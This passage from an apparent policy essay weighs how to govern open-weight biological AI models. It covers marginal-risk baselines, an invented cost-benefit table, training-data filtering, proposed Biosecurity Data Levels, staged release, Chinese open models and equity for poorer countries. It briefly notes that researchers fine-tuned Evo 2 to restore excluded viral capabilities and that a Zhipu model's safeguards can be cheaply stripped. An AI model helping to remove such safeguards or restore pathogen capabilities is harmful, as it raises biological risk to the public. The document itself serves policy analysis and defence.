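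This is much better than testing a model only with its safeguards intact, but the baseline keeps moving. If each new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet after ten releases the public has a far more dangerous model than anyone would have approved at the start. Tse and colleagues recognise this and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A regulator could also fix the baseline at a particular date, as OpenAI does when it measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021.

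An example with invented numbers shows the effect of an assumed probability. A university has trained a model that designs proteins. Publishing the weights would bring $200 million of benefits over the model's useful life, through better medicines and cheaper research, but it would also slightly increase the chance of a disaster. The expected harm is that increase multiplied by the cost of the disaster.

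| Added chance of a disaster (invented) | If it costs $10 billion | If it costs $1 trillion | If it costs $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |

Publishing is worthwhile in seven of the nine cases and very harmful in the other two. For a disaster that costs $1 trillion, publishing stops being worthwhile when it adds about 1 in 5,000 to the chance of the disaster. No study can show whether the real figure for a model is above or below such a threshold. The uplift trials were too small, and the chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out. Careful people who accept all the published evidence can therefore still disagree about release.

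The example also overstates the case for publication because it leaves out the university's other options. If a hosted version with checks on users would deliver $160 million of the benefits at almost no risk, publishing the weights would add only the remaining $40 million. Publishing would then not be worthwhile if it added more than a 1 in 25,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Hosting also lets the university change its mind as it learns more, which is valuable even if the model turns out to be harmless.

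If a rival has already published an equally good model, the added risk of a second one is small, but so is the added benefit. Developers who cite marginal risk to defend a release should measure its benefits the same way.

### Leaving dangerous data out

A developer can also leave the most dangerous material out of a model's training data and then publish the model. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released its DNA model Evo 2 openly in February 2025. It had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data. As intended, the model performed poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect humans. The company EvolutionaryScale similarly filtered viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data for the open version of its protein model ESM3.

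Researchers later trained Evo 2 further and partly restored what its developers had left out. Outsiders could look for this weakness because the model's weights were open.

Filtering training data is still one of the better safeguards for an open model. Tse and colleagues report that language models trained on filtered data resist later tampering far better than models whose developers tried to remove dangerous knowledge after training, and lose no ability on unrelated tasks. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers are making their "best guess" about which viral data to exclude, because they have no expert guidance. Filtering's value also depends on how easily the excluded data can be found, since anyone can train the published model on data that is still on the web. Pannu would therefore control access to the riskiest data itself.

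### The proposal to control new pathogen data

In February 2026, Pannu and her co-authors published a plan for this that sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) is the fuller version. Another version, by a partly different group of authors, appeared in Science as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026).

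| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals move between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
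| BDL-3 | How easily viruses likely to infect humans spread, how severe they are, and how they resist immunity or treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural forms | Screening in advance, inside a secure computing environment |

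In a secure environment of this kind, scientists bring their software to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY system already lets researchers study health records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop users from removing the weights of models trained there on the most hazardous data. The top levels would therefore also limit open release, but only for models trained on that data.

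The rules would apply only to new data, so anything already public would stay public. If a pathogen were causing a serious outbreak, officials would lift the restrictions on its data so that doctors and vaccine makers could share it quickly.

The plan requires Congress to pass a statute that creates an independent Pathogen Data Board and directs it to write rules. Unlike the White House's funding conditions, these rules would apply to every scientist who produces such data, whoever pays for the work. The lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. If Congress were slow to act, the National Institutes of Health could write a first version for the scientists it funds.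 The plan doesn't specify penalties, so Congress would have to add them.

Bloomfield and colleagues say that researchers at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. Axios reported that these researchers, more than 100 of them, had endorsed the framework itself, which Bloomfield and colleagues do not claim. They devised its five levels themselves and call them preliminary.

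One good reason to start with data is that new measurements of how a virus behaves require a laboratory, skilled staff and time, whereas code is free and computing power is easy to rent. Epoch's researchers also think progress in biological AI depends more on good data than on computing power. Controls on data would also affect small models that fall far below the computing limits in California's and New York's laws. And if the most dangerous data stayed secure, developers could publish more of their models with less worry, because people who downloaded a model would have less of that data to train it on.

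The biggest scientific doubt is how much a model can learn from data that is already public. The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs measurements of a virus's behaviour to predict that behaviour well. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, controls on new measurements would do less good, and the levels would need revision.

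A second difficulty is legal. A law requiring permission to publish data would raise the same free speech problem as a licence for software. The government has usually made requests instead. In late 2011, a federal advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of bird flu experiments. Within months it had completely reversed its position on one paper and mostly reversed it on the other, and both were eventually published. A statute would have a better chance in court if its definitions were clear and narrow, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the Board to write them. BDL-1 will need an especially careful definition, since it could cover new sequences from viruses that infect crops or farm animals.

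### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release lets a developer look for problems on the way to publishing a model's weights. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months while watching for misuse. Z.AI used a different sequence for its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first because of its dual-use risks, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

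Tse and colleagues propose that a model's risk should determine how it is released. A developer could publish a "green" model in full, would release a "yellow" model in stages or only to vetted users, and would suspend the release of a "red" one. The developer should judge the model by the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make from it. This is all company policy, and no regulator checks whether a developer has chosen the right colour.

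Staged release is useful only if a bad result can stop the last stage, the release of the weights. A company that has announced a release date will find it awkward to cancel, and its competitors may publish their own weights in the meantime. The waiting period also helps computer security more than biosecurity. Software companies can use a few weeks to repair the flaws a model finds. DNA suppliers could update their screening in that time, but hospitals and vaccine makers could do little.

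For the riskiest biological models, it would make more sense for developers to keep the weights on a server permanently and let verified scientists use them there, as in the managed-access and know-your-customer plans described in the previous section. Google DeepMind already restricts its protein-design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

### Chinese open models

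American restrictions would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing their models, and many of the best open general-purpose models are Chinese. In a report published on 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, wrote that American businesses increasingly choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

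Among the companies the chairs investigated, Airbnb uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The chairs accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

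The chairs' main security evidence concerns hacking. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairs add that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Such cheap removal would worry biosecurity specialists too, but the chairs' opening argument is about cyberattacks and commercial dependence, and a model's skill at hacking is poor evidence of how well it could help with a biological virus.

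The committee chairs do not want to end open release. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), in which the House Select Committee on China announced the findings, says the committees also examined whether American strategy gives companies a capable and affordable open alternative to Chinese models. Their first recommendation is to build one. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

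Those measures could reduce dependence on China, but they would do little for biosecurity. A rule for contractors binds companies that want government business, while a would-be attacker can still download the same weights. Zhipu is already on a Commerce Department list that restricts what Americans may export to it, but this does not stop anyone from downloading its models. More American open models would help businesses, but they would also give attackers more options unless the developers tested them carefully for biological dangers.

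*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (August 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies. Politics surely plays a part, since the chairs present Chinese models as Beijing's strategy to gain market share and create lasting dependence. The technical point about removable safeguards applies equally to American open models.

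China's models weaken the case for strict American limits on open general-purpose models. If an equally capable Chinese model is already available, keeping an American one closed denies an attacker very little. The case for limits is stronger where the United States is clearly ahead, or where a biological model has an ability that no open model offers. A rule could account for this by requiring developers to compare a model with the world's best open models before publishing its weights.

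Restricting the most dangerous models everywhere would require an agreement with China. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that an agreement is in both countries' interest because an engineered disease would threaten them both. He suggests that American intelligence agencies monitor online forums for work on harmful biological models, and that the two governments share some of what they learn. He also wants common standards for private laboratories. Trump's opposition to such cooperation makes an early agreement unlikely. But the framework by Tse and colleagues shows that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts that some models should not have open weights. The House chairs also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, for its own reasons.

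### What restriction would mean for poorer countries

Scientists in poorer countries have the most to lose from badly designed restrictions. A laboratory in Botswana may not be able to afford a hosted model, and an American company may not recognise the university that vouches for its staff. Open weights let the laboratory adapt a model to local diseases and keep using it if a foreign company changes its prices or a foreign government orders a shutdown. The June order that took Anthropic's models offline gave scientists everywhere a reason to want their own copies of models.

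In *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026) list dependence on foreign digital platforms among the weaknesses of biosecurity in Africa. They also want African governments to have a say in writing international standards, and raise concerns about equity of access to these technologies.

Masisi and colleagues reviewed African AI strategies and biosafety bodies and found that almost none covered AI-assisted biological design. There are too few inspectors, and their job is to check physical laboratories. Countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most from an engineered epidemic, even if nobody there had used the model that helped to cause it. The findings are not an argument for publishing everything. Masisi and colleagues would begin by training staff, adding questions about AI to existing research reviews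 and setting basic expectations for DNA screening. These steps would be useful whether models were open or closed.

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. A board in Washington that controlled access to pathogen data could revive that dispute if African or Asian laboratories supplied virus data and then had to ask Americans for permission to use it. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, partly addresses this problem by requiring users to register and to credit the scientists who supplied the data. Thirty-eight of the models in Epoch's count used GISAID data for training, so registration evidently does not prevent research.

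Bloomfield and colleagues hope that other countries will adopt similar rules, because data moves easily across borders and a strict country gains little if its neighbours publish everything. They propose that Congress pay to build a secure computing platform so that small laboratories could comply, with user fees going toward its running costs. Free or cheap access for scientists in poorer countries would add modestly to the cost and give their governments a practical reason to adopt similar rules.
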